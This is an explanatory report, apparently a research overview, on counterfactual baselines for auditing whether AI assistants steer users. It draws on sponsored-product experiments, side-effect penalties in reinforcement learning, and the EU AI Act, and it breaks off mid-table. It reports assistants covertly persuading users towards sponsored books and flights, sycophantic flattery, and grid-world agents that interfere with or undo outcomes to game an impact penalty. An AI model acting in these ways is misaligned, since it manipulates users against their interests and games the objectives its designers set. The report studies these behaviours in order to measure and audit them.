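# Counterfactual baselines for measuring where a conversation was steered

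## What it means to say a conversation was steered

By the end of a conversation with an AI assistant, people have often formed a new opinion, narrowed their options, or bought something. Some of that change comes from the user, some from the facts, and some from the assistant. To isolate the assistant's part, an investigator needs a counterfactual baseline, which is a stated assumption about what would have happened with something else in the assistant's place, such as the same model without its commercial instructions, a different model, or a search engine. Steering is movement of the conversation, or of its outcome, in a particular direction relative to that baseline. It need not be intentional or harmful. The methods for measuring it come from causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect), audits of recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or product), and experiments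 on persuasion.

Advertising has made steering a practical concern. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and stated in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence the answers. That claim is about two versions of the same conversation, one with an advertising business behind it and one without, so nobody can check it by reading answers from only one.

### Five broadband plans

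In a hypothetical example, a price-comparison website runs an assistant that helps people choose among five broadband plans, P, Q, R, S and T. The website's owner is the operator, meaning the company that deploys the model and writes its instructions. The operator earns a commission on every sale of plan S and nothing on the others.

A user writes that they work from home and need a new internet connection. The assistant asks whether they make many video calls. The user says they do and that the calls freeze in the evenings, so the assistant explains that video depends on upload speed and that R and S have the fastest uploads. The user asks how those two differ. The assistant replies that R costs 40 dollars a month and S costs 48, but that the price of S stays fixed for two years while the price of R may rise after one. The user picks S, and everything the assistant told them was true.

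The transcript alone doesn't show whether the assistant steered the user, because it fits two explanations. Perhaps any competent assistant would have asked about video calls, and this user, who hates surprise bills, would have chosen S regardless. Or perhaps an assistant with no commission at stake would have asked about budget first, and the user would have chosen R. Even the opening question could have steered the user, though it names no plan. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, a 2026 stress test of simulated shopping agents, focuses on the possibility that an agent's questions can carry commercial influence as well as its answers.

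Researchers sometimes measure "steering" from transcripts alone. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people. A model labelled each turn by whether the assistant ended with a follow-up question or a request for information, and whether the user went along with it. Users went along in 18.3% of turns and did not in another 24.6%; in the rest, the assistant made no such attempt. This is a useful measure of uptake, but it would count the broadband user as steered for answering the question about video calls, even if they were about to bring up the calls themselves. It would also miss a decisive remark that ended without a question. The rate of steering in the counterfactual sense could therefore be higher or lower than 18.3%.

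### The outcome nobody observes

A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. The history is everything that precedes a given reply, including the user's latest message. The system prompt is a set of instructions from the operator that the model receives before the conversation and the user normally never sees. To write a reply, a language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one, and repeats. This random drawing is called sampling, and because of it the same history can produce different replies on different runs. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) treats the model, its system prompt and its sampling settings together as a "policy", a rule that gives the probability of each possible reply to any history.

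The user writes half of the conversation history. An early reply from the assistant changes what the user says next, which changes the assistant's later replies, so swapping in a different assistant can change the rest of the conversation.

Causal inference deals with such branches through potential outcomes. Write Yᵢ(actual) for what user i does after talking to the actual assistant, and Yᵢ(baseline) for what the same user, on the same evening, would do under the baseline. Let each equal 1 if the user picks S and 0 if not. The effect on that one user is then

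Yᵢ(actual) − Yᵢ(baseline)

which is 1 if the assistant moved the user to S, −1 if it moved them away, and 0 if it made no difference to the choice. Nobody ever sees both terms. Sending the broadband user back for a second conversation, this time with the baseline assistant, would not supply the missing one, because by now they know about upload speeds and price guarantees. Their Y(actual) is 1. Their Y(baseline) could be either.

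Averages are within reach, though. The usual target is

τ = E[Yᵢ(actual) − Yᵢ(baseline)]

where E stands for the average over a stated population of users and over the luck of sampling. This is the estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. Each condition under comparison is an arm. If chance alone decides which users go to which arm, the two groups differ only by luck, and the difference between their averages estimates τ. Fresh and Shin add some conditions that are easy to break with live AI systems: one user's conversation must not affect another's, and the policy must stay the same throughout, which fails if the company updates the model halfway or the assistant carries memories from one user to the next.

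Suppose 1,000 users talk to each assistant, and 340 pick S in the actual arm compared with 220 in the baseline arm. The estimate is 12 percentage points of steering towards S, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 16. The assistant could have moved 12% of users to S and nobody away from it, or 20% to S and 8% away.

The average puts a lower limit on the probability that the assistant steered a particular user who picked S. Ignoring sampling error, 34% of users pick S under the actual assistant, and at most 22% would pick it under both that assistant and the baseline. So at least 12 in every 34 users who chose S, about 35%, would have chosen differently under the baseline, and the true share could be as high as 100%. A randomised comparison can therefore support the claim that this assistant steers its users towards S, but it cannot identify which buyers were steered.

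An estimand must also specify what stays fixed. Fresh and Shin list nine candidates, including the effect of swapping the whole policy, the effect of changing one message while keeping the earlier history the same, and the effect of a feature such as civility. The 12 points measure the effect of the policy swap. If the commission instruction also made the assistant warmer or more long-winded, the 12 points include the effects of those changes, and randomising users between the assistants does not separate them out.

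*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a real experiment close to the invented one. People chose an eBook from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. They picked a sponsored title 61.2% of the time after chatting with a model instructed to promote those titles, 26.8% of the time when the chat merely listed them first in neutral language, and 22.4% of the time on an ordinary search page that also ranked them higher. The effect is therefore 34.4 points against the neutral chat and 38.8 points against the search page. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the effect of the instructions to promote, while the second also includes the effect of replacing a search page with a chat. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Tappin, 2026) points out that even the sign of an effect can depend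 on the baseline. Asking the users would have been a poor substitute for the comparison, since only 22.3% of those who chatted with the persuading model reported noticing any bias.

### Persuasion, manipulation and other neighbours

Steering is a measured difference. Most words people use alongside it describe how someone tries to produce that difference or whether they should.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion works through facts and reasons that the person is free to weigh. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that aims at a false belief. The paper treats nudging separately, as a change to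 how the options are laid out.

Any of these can produce the same 12-point difference. The broadband assistant might have explained upload speeds honestly, hidden a discount on R, or just put S at the top of the list. A model can also steer without attempting to influence anyone, if it has absorbed a habit of mentioning one provider. A failed attempt at manipulation doesn't steer the user's choice, though Akbulut and colleagues would still count it as a harm because of what it was meant to do to the person's reasoning.

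The difference from the baseline also doesn't show whether the user was worse off. An assistant that talks someone out of a ruinous loan is steering too. In the eBook experiment, people who had talked with the persuading model were no less likely than the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After participants learned which titles were sponsored, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points.

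Other documents use the word less neutrally. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and gives selective emphasis and concealment of relevant facts as examples. That rule concerns motive and method. The EU's AI Act combines method with counterfactual effect. It prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Tappin could find no baseline specified for that counterfactual in either the Act or its guidelines.

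Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with, flatter or validate their users, is awkward to measure because its direction changes from person to person. A sycophantic broadband assistant pushes users who already like S further towards S, and users who already like R further towards R. The average movement towards S may therefore be close to zero, even though the assistant has strengthened nearly every user's existing preference. Evaluators can avoid this problem by recording each user's leaning at the start and scoring movement towards it.

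"Activation steering" refers to steering a model, whereas this report is about steering a conversation or the person having it. Activation steering means editing a model's internal state while it runs, usually by adding a vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, to the signals at one layer. For example, *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) added a vector that separates user-like from assistant-like writing, at varying strengths. The model's score for sounding like a real user, on a five-point scale, was 1.53 without the edit. It rose to 3.42 with steering in one direction and fell to 1.05 in the other.

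### Scoring direction

To measure how far something leans "towards S", an auditor needs a direction score, which is a signed number for how far it leans towards a named target. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, give a method that applies directly here, which is to specify an intervention, an outcome, and a function that converts the outcome into a number. For a conversation, the intervention is replacing the assistant with the baseline, and the function is the direction score. The auditor must still choose which of several possible outcomes to score.

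| What is scored | A direction score towards plan S | Value in the broadband example |
|---|---|---|
| Each reply | +1 if it recommends S alone, −1 if it advises against S, 0 otherwise | 0, 0, 0 |
| The path | For each turn, +1 for a consideration that favours S and −1 for one that counts against it, averaged over turns | +0.67 |
| The user's choice | 1 if the user picks S, 0 otherwise | 1 |
| The user's belief | Rating of S from 0 to 100 afterwards, minus the rating beforehand | Nobody asked |

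The assistant never recommended S outright, so its replies score zero. The path score counts the question about video calls and the remark about upload speed. The last turn adds nothing to it because the higher price and the price guarantee cancel out. Steering is measured by subtracting the baseline's average from each score. If the baseline assistant also asks about video calls, its path may also score +0.67.

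Replies are the easiest to score because no user has to be present. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier test in which the system prompt told a travel assistant about sponsoring airlines and the user needed a flight to Mumbai. Across ten open models, 46.9% of replies recommended the sponsored flight, which cost roughly twice as much as a rival on a comparable schedule. That figure is the rate in one arm, not a difference between two. Interpreting it as steering assumes that an assistant without the sponsorship cue would seldom recommend paying double. This assumption is plausible here but would be much less so for plans R and S, which each have merits.

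Their work also shows how a faulty scorer can make sponsorship seem to have little effect. In their first attempt, the model that judged the replies had a limit of 64 tokens and used all of them on hidden reasoning. It returned no verdicts, so every trial defaulted to "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, whereas the earlier study had implied about 65% for one of its models.

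Reply scores also cannot replace measurements of people. In studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues in a model's messages and separately measured participants' belief, on a scale of 0 to 100, and their willingness to act. How often the model used the cues did not consistently predict how much participants' beliefs or willingness to act changed. The assistant's effect on belief must be measured as the difference between the two arms' before-and-after changes, not as the change in one arm, because people who only read a list of plans may also come to favor S.

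### How much changed, and which way

There is another way to compare an assistant with a baseline, which needs no target at all: ask how different their replies are. For any given history, a model assigns a probability to every reply it could give, and the probabilities add up to 1. That is a probability distribution over replies. The standard measure of the gap between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

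KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

Here p is the actual assistant's distribution, q is the baseline's, and the sum runs over every possible reply y. For each reply drawn from the actual assistant, we take the logarithm of how many times more likely it was under p than under q, then average over many draws. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

KL divergence measures how much an assistant's replies differ from the baseline but not in which direction, because it treats all replies alike, whatever they recommend. Suppose we sort replies by which of five plans they recommend, and the baseline recommends each plan 20% of the time. One assistant recommends S 40% of the time and each of the others 15%. A second recommends R 40% of the time and each of the others 15%. Both have a KL divergence from the baseline of 0.105 (using natural logarithms),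 yet the first recommends S 20 percentage points more often than the baseline does, and the second 5 points less often. An assistant that differed from the baseline only by opening every message with a cheerful greeting could have a higher divergence than either.

The order of the two distributions matters too. With the actual assistant first, as in the formula, the measure responds most to replies that the baseline would hardly ever give. With the baseline first, it responds most to replies that the baseline would give but the assistant has dropped. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) draws the same distinction for models before and after fine-tuning. If the broadband assistant never recommends plan P and divides its recommendations equally among the other four, the divergence is 0.22 with the assistant first and infinite with the baseline first. The second order is therefore more sensitive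 for an auditor worried about omissions, although infinite values are a nuisance in practice.

There are too many possible replies for anyone to compute the sum exactly. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, describe the usual shortcut, which is to sample some replies from p and average the log ratios. The estimate is right on average but so noisy that it is sometimes negative, which the true divergence can never be. They reduce the noise by computing the exact divergence over all possible next tokens at each step of a sampled reply, instead of using only the token that was drawn. Both methods need the probabilities that the two models assign to text, which an outside auditor of a commercial assistant may not have.

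KL divergence can also be measured at each turn of a conversation. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) does this for several models by giving them and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same growing history. In a rewriting task with increasingly contradictory instructions, the running average settled near 15 for Llama 3.1 70B and 17.5 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller model stayed further from the reference, but we can't tell from the divergence whether its text had grown chattier, shorter or more formal. The researchers used a separate model to judge quality.

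The two kinds of measure work best together. A direction score detects only movement towards the target the auditor named, so an assistant that doesn't influence the choice of S but talks users into a longer contract will score zero on "towards S". KL divergence would detect that change, along with every harmless change of style. A large divergence at some turn, with no movement towards the named target, is a reason to read the replies from both arms and check whether the auditor named the wrong target.

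## Choosing the baseline and judging whether it is neutral

The 12 points of steering towards plan S came from subtracting a baseline in which 22% of users picked it. Both figures would have been different if the comparison group had used a search page, asked a friend or chosen at random. An auditor therefore has to choose the baseline before measuring anything, and the right choice depends on the question. The table lists the usual options.

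| In place of the assistant | What the difference measures | In the broadband example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's state before the conversation | All movement during the conversation, whatever caused it | The user's leaning among the five plans on opening the chat |
| No assistant at all | The effect of offering the assistant | The website has no chat, and users manage however they can |
| A search engine or leaflet | The effect of a conversation rather than a page of information | Users get a comparison table of the five plans |
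| A human adviser | The effect of automating the advice | Users phone a call centre |
| The same model without the suspect instruction | The effect of that instruction | The system prompt no longer mentions commission |
| Another model | How this model's habits differ from another's | A rival company's model gets the same system prompt |
| Random choice | How far choices depart from an even spread | Each plan gets 20% |

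For an accusation against the operator, the natural baseline is the same model without the commission instruction, because everything else stays the same. This baseline can't reveal a preference for S that the model picked up in training, since both arms share that preference and the subtraction removes it. Using a different model as the baseline may reveal the preference, but the result will also include the effects of every other difference between the two models.

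Removing an instruction is different from reversing it. Tappin describes an experiment, published in *Science*, in which people discussed a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. In one version, the experimenters told the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The difference between the two groups then includes the effects of both flattery and condemnation. Suppose flattery raised people's conviction that they were right by 5 points and condemnation lowered it by 7. The measured difference would be 12 points, and anyone who treated the condemning chatbot as neutral would estimate the effect of flattery at more than twice its actual size.

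The same study found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. Tappin points out that a spouse or close friend might be much more indulgent. An auditor who uses a human adviser as the baseline therefore has to specify which human. Leaflets can also be one-sided, as were the cards that Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group.

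Even a "no assistant" baseline needs a description of what people do instead. In a trial of Therabot, a chatbot for mental-health treatment, the comparison group spent four weeks on a waiting list and got nothing else. Critics objected that knowing you are waiting for treatment may worsen symptoms, which would make the chatbot look better than it is.

Random choice is the easiest baseline to compute, and audits of recommender systems use it in the form of a random recommender. It can overstate steering, though, because people don't choose broadband plans at random. If S is the best plan, half of all users might pick it unprompted, and measuring against the 20% expected from random choice would attribute 30 percentage points to the assistant that came from the plan's merits.

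### Starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction

Researchers who train AI agents by rewarding them have run into the same problem. An agent with the task of carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way. Its designer can't list every breakable object in advance, so one idea is to subtract a penalty for changing the world. The designer then has to decide what the change is relative to. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

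r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, which depends on the world's state s and the agent's action a at time t. The baseline state is s′, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They tested three choices of s′ on agents in small grid worlds.

The simplest baseline is the **starting state**, the world as it was when the agent began. In one test world, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do without touching the sushi. With two of the three distance measures, it learned to take the dish off the belt, because a customer eating the sushi would have changed the world. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

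The **inaction** baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, as it did in another environment, where a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. With several of the distance measures, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so a broken vase was closer to the baseline.

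**Stepwise inaction** skips only the agent's latest action and keeps everything it did before. The agent is penalized once, when it rescues the vase, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. This baseline avoided both faults in the tests, but a simple version of it misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already has a vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues fix this with "inaction rollouts", which run both branches forward with no further action from the agent and compare the two futures.

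These agents moved objects around a grid and did not converse, so applying the three baselines to conversations is an analogy that goes beyond the original work. The analogy is still useful because each fault has a counterpart in conversations.

In a conversation, the starting state is what the user believed or preferred when they opened the chat. Suppose the broadband user leans towards R, but halfway through, a neighbour texts to say their R connection keeps failing, and the user switches to S. A before-and-after comparison counts that as movement towards S during the conversation, although the neighbour caused it. An assistant trained to minimise this measure would be the equivalent of the sushi thief, because it would discourage people from changing their minds even when they had learned something for themselves.

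The inaction baseline here is the same user on the same evening with no assistant. The neighbour's text now arrives in both arms, so it doesn't contribute to the difference, but all the help the assistant gives still does. A user who learns that video calls depend on upload speed, and buys accordingly, has moved relative to inaction. A developer who penalised that movement could end up with an assistant that explains upload speeds and then talks the user back into the plan they would have bought without knowing about them. An auditor who finds a large difference from inaction may therefore be measuring how useful the assistant is.

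Stepwise inaction keeps the conversation up to some turn and replaces only the next reply. It is the natural baseline for finding the turn where a conversation changed direction, but it has the delay problem. The question about video calls names no plan, so that reply scores zero. By the next turn, the history includes the user's complaint about frozen calls, so a baseline assistant would talk about upload speed too. Each reply differs little from its own baseline, and the measurement misses the effect of the opening question. The equivalent of a rollout is to let both versions of the conversation continue to the end before scoring them.

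An auditor must also decide what counts as "doing nothing" in a conversation. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest that an AI system could count as doing nothing when it outputs an empty string. For a chatbot, that means silence, which can have large consequences. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so an agent that spills coffee in the car receives no penalty relative to that baseline. Similarly, a broadband user's current contract might be set to renew on plan S at midnight. The user ends up on S if the assistant says nothing, so a comparison with silence would show no steering even if the assistant pushes S hard.

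*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) suggests using a default policy that experts know to be safe, but warns that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. In a conversation, the default would be a plain, competent answer to the user's message. This is a better baseline than silence, but someone has to decide what that answer contains.

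Lindner and colleagues also argue that some offsetting is desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase indoors. Assistants do something similar when they correct themselves. If the broadband assistant overstates the speed of R in one reply and gives the right figure in the next, a turn-by-turn audit will show a push towards R followed by a push away from it, while a comparison of whole conversations may show no difference. Both results are right, but an auditor who reported only the turn-by-turn result would make a harmless conversation look as though it involved a lot of steering.

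### One experiment against five baselines

The eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows how much the choice of baseline matters. They recruited 2,012 frequent eBook readers, who each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Besides the three arms already described (open persuasion, a chat that merely listed sponsored books first, and a search page that did the same), the experiment had two more in which the model tried to persuade. In one, participants got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. In the other, they instructed the model to hide what it was doing. Participants in the chat arms talked to one of five leading models, and the results did not differ significantly between models.

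The assistant under test here is the open persuader, with which 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book.

| Baseline | Share choosing a sponsored book | Effect of open persuasion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20.0% | +41.2 |
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | +38.8 |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral wording | 26.8% | +34.4 |
| Covert persuasion | 40.7% | +20.5 |
| Persuasion with warning and label | 55.5% | +5.7 |

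For a shop considering replacing its search page with a persuasive chatbot, the relevant figure is 38.8 points. The last two rows compare one way of persuading with another. The shop would lose 5.7 points by warning its customers, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison with chance is more informative here than it would be for broadband. A fifth of the books were randomly chosen to be sponsored, so whichever book a reader likes best has a one in five chance of being sponsored. As long as nothing in the shop favours the sponsored titles, a careful reader with strong tastes is therefore expected to pick one 20% of the time, the same as someone choosing blindly. This lets the 20% rate stand in for a shop with no promotion, which the experiment didn't include.

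The search page and the neutral chat both put sponsored books at the top, so an auditor who treated either as a promotion-free baseline would slightly underestimate the total effect of promotion. Of the 41.2 points, 2.4 come from putting sponsored books first on a search page, 4.4 from moving from the search page to the chat, and 34.4 from the instruction to persuade.

Only the last of those three is clearly different from zero. Salvi and colleagues conclude that a chat interface alone gives sellers little extra leverage over search, but their standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 10 around the 4.4-point estimate. They planned the sample to detect effects of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect of the chat format, which could still matter to a large retailer.

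### When the sign changes

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of an effect, as Tappin points out. In medical trials, for example, the same drug can look helpful compared with a placebo and harmful compared with the best existing treatment.

The covert persuader in the eBook experiment allows a test of this. With that model, 40.7% of participants chose a sponsored book, 18.3 points more than with the search page and 20.5 points fewer than with the open persuader. A shop that switched from open to covert persuasion could truthfully say it had cut sponsored choices by a third, while a regulator who compared the same assistant with a search page would find that it nearly doubled them. The covert arm ran in February 2026 and the other two arms ran in January, so these comparisons cross two waves of recruitment, but a few weeks' difference on the same platform is unlikely to explain gaps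 of this size.

Tappin is right that changing the baseline can change the sign, but this happens only if the assistant's result falls between the results of two baselines. In the eBook experiment, that requires using another persuader as a baseline, because all three persuading models moved people towards sponsored books when compared with chance, the search page or the neutral chat. Since the sign can depend on the baseline, it is worth publishing the rate in every arm as well as the differences, so that readers can subtract whichever baseline they think appropriate.

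The evidence Tappin collects from other fields is more mixed. In one study of loneliness, 15 minutes with GPT-3 helped about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone didn't help. The chatbot's effect is therefore positive compared with YouTube or sitting alone, and about zero compared with the stranger. Tappin suggests that it might be negative compared with time with friends or family, but the study didn't test this. For factual knowledge, people who used a chatbot ended up better informed about crime rates and vaccine safety than people who looked nothing up, and about as well informed as people who searched the web. Compared with material written by scientific organisations, the results varied, and some experiments found that the chatbot left people less accurate. The sign does appear to change here, but across different studies with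 different topics and older models, so this is weaker evidence than the eBook experiment.

A baseline can also reach a different number of people than the chatbot does. Tappin makes this point about political campaigns, where a chatbot may be more persuasive than a video advert but few voters want to spend five or ten minutes talking to one. Suppose a campaign contacts 1,000 people. If 20 of them talk to the chatbot and it persuades 10% of those, the campaign gains 2 supporters. If 600 watch an advert that persuades 1% of them, it gains 6. The chatbot is ten times as persuasive per person but gains the campaign only a third as many supporters, so researchers have to specify whether the estimand averages over people who had a conversation or everyone the campaign tried to reach.

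None of this makes all baselines equally good for a given purpose. Tappin's view is that no counterfactual is intrinsically more correct than another, but that anyone asking what chatbots do to society should compare them with whatever people would otherwise have been doing. That is usually a mixture. Suppose 60% of the broadband users would otherwise have used a search page and 40% would have asked a friend. Of the search group, 34% pick S with the assistant and 22% would have picked it after searching, a difference of +12. Of the friend group, 34% also pick S with the assistant, but 45% would have picked it on a friend's advice, a difference of −11. The overall effect is

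0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × (−11) = 2.8 points

The weights have to come from evidence about what the assistant replaces, such as browsing records, time-use diaries, or experiments in which people give up a service for a while. Browsing records miss whatever happens offline, and people's reports of what they would have done are unreliable. The mixture also shifts as more people use assistants. In Tappin's example, the friend you would have called may now be busy with a chatbot too.

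### Is any baseline neutral?

An operator accused of steering may answer that the baseline is slanted too, and often it is. Five broadband plans have to appear in some order. Alphabetical order puts P first, sorting by price favours the cheapest plan, and sorting by upload speed favours R and S. The problem is worse in a chat, because the assistant can discuss only one or two plans at a time and must choose which to discuss first.

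A baseline can pass one test of neutrality and fail another, as the neutral chat in the eBook experiment did. Salvi and colleagues compared the descriptions of sponsored and other books on features such as length, emotional tone and confidence. The differences were close to zero in the neutral chat, whereas with the open persuader, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Yet users of the neutral chat still chose sponsored books 26.8% of the time, significantly above the 20% expected by chance, probably because the sponsored books came first.

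If the order is shuffled for each user, no plan has an advantage on average, though each user still sees one of them first. But treating the plans equally is itself a standard that needs defending. If T is overpriced and unreliable, a shuffled list gives it more customers than a list ranked by quality would, so an operator could reasonably say that the shuffled list steers people towards T.

This dispute is harder to settle when the topic is political. An assistant discussing a proposed tax could give both sides equal space, weight them by the evidence, follow the balance of expert or public opinion, or decline to take part. Each approach sets a different baseline. Equal space seems fair for a disagreement about values, but on the safety of a vaccine it favours whichever side has less evidence. People who disagree about the tax may also disagree about whether it is a question of values or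 of evidence, and measurement can't resolve that disagreement.

An auditor can make the result much more useful to people who disagree about neutrality by stating the baseline. Whether the leaflet is neutral doesn't affect the truth of a claim like "The assistant raises support for the tax by 6 points relative to a leaflet that gives each side 200 words." A critic who thinks the leaflet is biased can propose another.

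Reporting several baselines also shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose an operator objects to the search page as a baseline for the open persuader because it favours some books. The effect is 34.4 points against the neutral chat and 41.2 against chance, so switching baselines changes its size by a few points but doesn't change the conclusion. If the sign of the effect did depend on the baseline, that would be the main finding, and a report with only one comparison would not show it.

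Mirrored prompts use each side as the baseline for the other, so nobody has to decide what a neutral reply would be. An auditor asks for the case for the tax and then, in matching words, for the case against it, and compares the two replies for length, hedging and refusals. In the broadband example, the auditor swaps the commission. If 34% of users pick S when the operator earns commission on S, and 25% pick S when it earns the same commission on R, the 9-point difference measures the effect of moving the commission from R to S. The plans are identical in both runs, so their merits cancel out. The random choice of sponsored books in the eBook experiment works the same way, with thousands of titles instead of two plans.

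Mirroring has two weaknesses. First, it can't detect a push that both runs share, so an assistant that talks everyone into a longer contract, whoever pays the commission, would pass. Second, two prompts with matching wording can still call for different answers. If the evidence for one side of a political argument is much thinner, an honest assistant should produce a shorter or more heavily qualified case for it, and the mirrored test will score that as bias. A perfect score shows that the assistant treats the two sides alike, but whether it should is itself disputed.

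### The missing baseline in the EU's AI Act

The choice of baseline could also decide legal cases. The AI Act's ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), depends on what a person would "otherwise" have decided. Tappin finds no baseline specified and asks whether "otherwise" means with no AI at all, with a different version of the same AI, or with some other source of information.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set no general rule for choosing a baseline, but two passages imply different ones. The passage on manipulative techniques refers to decisions people would normally not have made "if they were not subjected to the manipulative techniques", which suggests comparing the system with the same system without the technique. The passage on deceptive techniques refers to behaviour that would not have happened without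 exposure to the AI system or to the deceptive content. The reference to the system itself suggests a comparison with no assistant at all.

The two baselines can give opposite answers. Imagine a lender whose loan ruins many of the people who take it. Without any assistant, 22% of applicants take the loan because the advertising is good. An honest assistant would bring that down to 10%. The lender's actual assistant uses manipulative techniques, and 22% take the loan. That is the same share as with no assistant, so by that baseline the assistant has had no net effect. But compared with the same assistant without the manipulation, it has led a net 12% of applicants into the loan.

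The second comparison seems closer to the purpose of the rule. The Commission requires a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats that link as a separate condition from the four that the Commission lists. A comparison with no assistant can't isolate the technique's effect, because it also includes the effects of everything else the assistant does. However, this is an inference from the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

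A measured difference also wouldn't settle a case by itself. According to the European Commission, the technique must have a substantial impact on behaviour, but the effect need not have happened yet if there is enough indication that it is likely. Authorities should normally consider the effect on an "average" individual in the targeted group. This legal concept, borrowed from consumer law, describes someone reasonably well informed and observant, and has little to do with the average in τ. The Commission notes that the consumer law test doesn't require proof that a practice affected a certain percentage of people. Where manipulation is tailored to the person, authorities may examine specific individuals instead. An experiment like the one on eBooks would be useful evidence that a technique works, but a court could find a violation without one. It could also dismiss a case despite a large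 measured effect, because the harm must be significant and losing about seven dollars on a book would probably not qualify.

The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Tappin says the Act became enforceable in August 2025, and in mid-2026 knew of no major enforcement case. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, amends Article 5 in response to AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The first manipulation cases may therefore have to settle what "otherwise" means.

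### A checklist for choosing

- **Write the question with "instead of" in it.** "Does the assistant steer people towards S?" has no single answer. "Do more people pick S with the commission instruction instead of the same prompt without it?" does.
- **Describe what happens in the baseline arm.** For "no assistant", say what users do with the time. For a human adviser, say who it is. For a changed prompt, give the full text, and check that it removes the suspect instruction without reversing it.
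- **Test the baseline for a lean of its own.** Score it towards the target in the same way as the assistant, and check order and omissions as well as wording.
- **Randomise or swap the target where possible.** If chance decides which plan earns the commission, the plans' merits cancel out.
- **Use at least two baselines.** One should remove only the suspected cause. Another should be what users would realistically do without the assistant.
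- **Choose before seeing the results, and publish the rate in every arm.** With several baselines available, an auditor who picks one afterwards can make the same assistant look harmless or alarming.

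## Comparing the assistant with a reference model or a reference prompt

An auditor who can send messages to the model behind an assistant can measure how its replies lean without recruiting any users. The procedure is short:

1. Freeze a history h.
2. Send h to each arm many times.
3. Score every reply for direction, with the same scorer in both arms.
4. Average the scores within each arm and subtract the baseline's average from the assistant's.

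Both arms respond to the same history h, so differences between users can't affect the result. The assistant's earlier actions in h are also the same in both arms, so this is the stepwise inaction baseline, which misses delayed effects. One history may be unusual, so the auditor repeats the procedure over a sample of histories.

Suppose a conversation history about broadband ends with the user asking which plan to buy, and the auditor collects 200 replies per arm. The deployed assistant recommends S in 48% of them. The same model with a plain reference prompt, which describes the five plans but leaves out the commission, recommends S in 21%. The reference model, from another vendor, recommends S in 35% with the same prompt. The assistant's rate is 27 points higher than the rate with the reference prompt (95% interval about 18 to 36) and 13 points higher than the reference model's (about 3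 to 23).

Only the 27-point difference isolates the effect of the instruction. The 13-point difference also reflects how the two models differ in training data, writing style, and skill at working out what a two-year price guarantee is worth. With the plain prompt, the second model recommends S 14 points more often than the first, which reduces the difference from 27 points to 13. An auditor who had only the second model would therefore report about half of the instruction's effect. The auditor also couldn't tell from this comparison whether the second model recommends S more often because of better judgement or its own bias.

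It also matters which prompt the second model gets. Suppose the auditor tries it with the commission prompt too:

| | Plain prompt | Commission prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own model | 21% | 48% |
| Another vendor's model | 35% | 50% |

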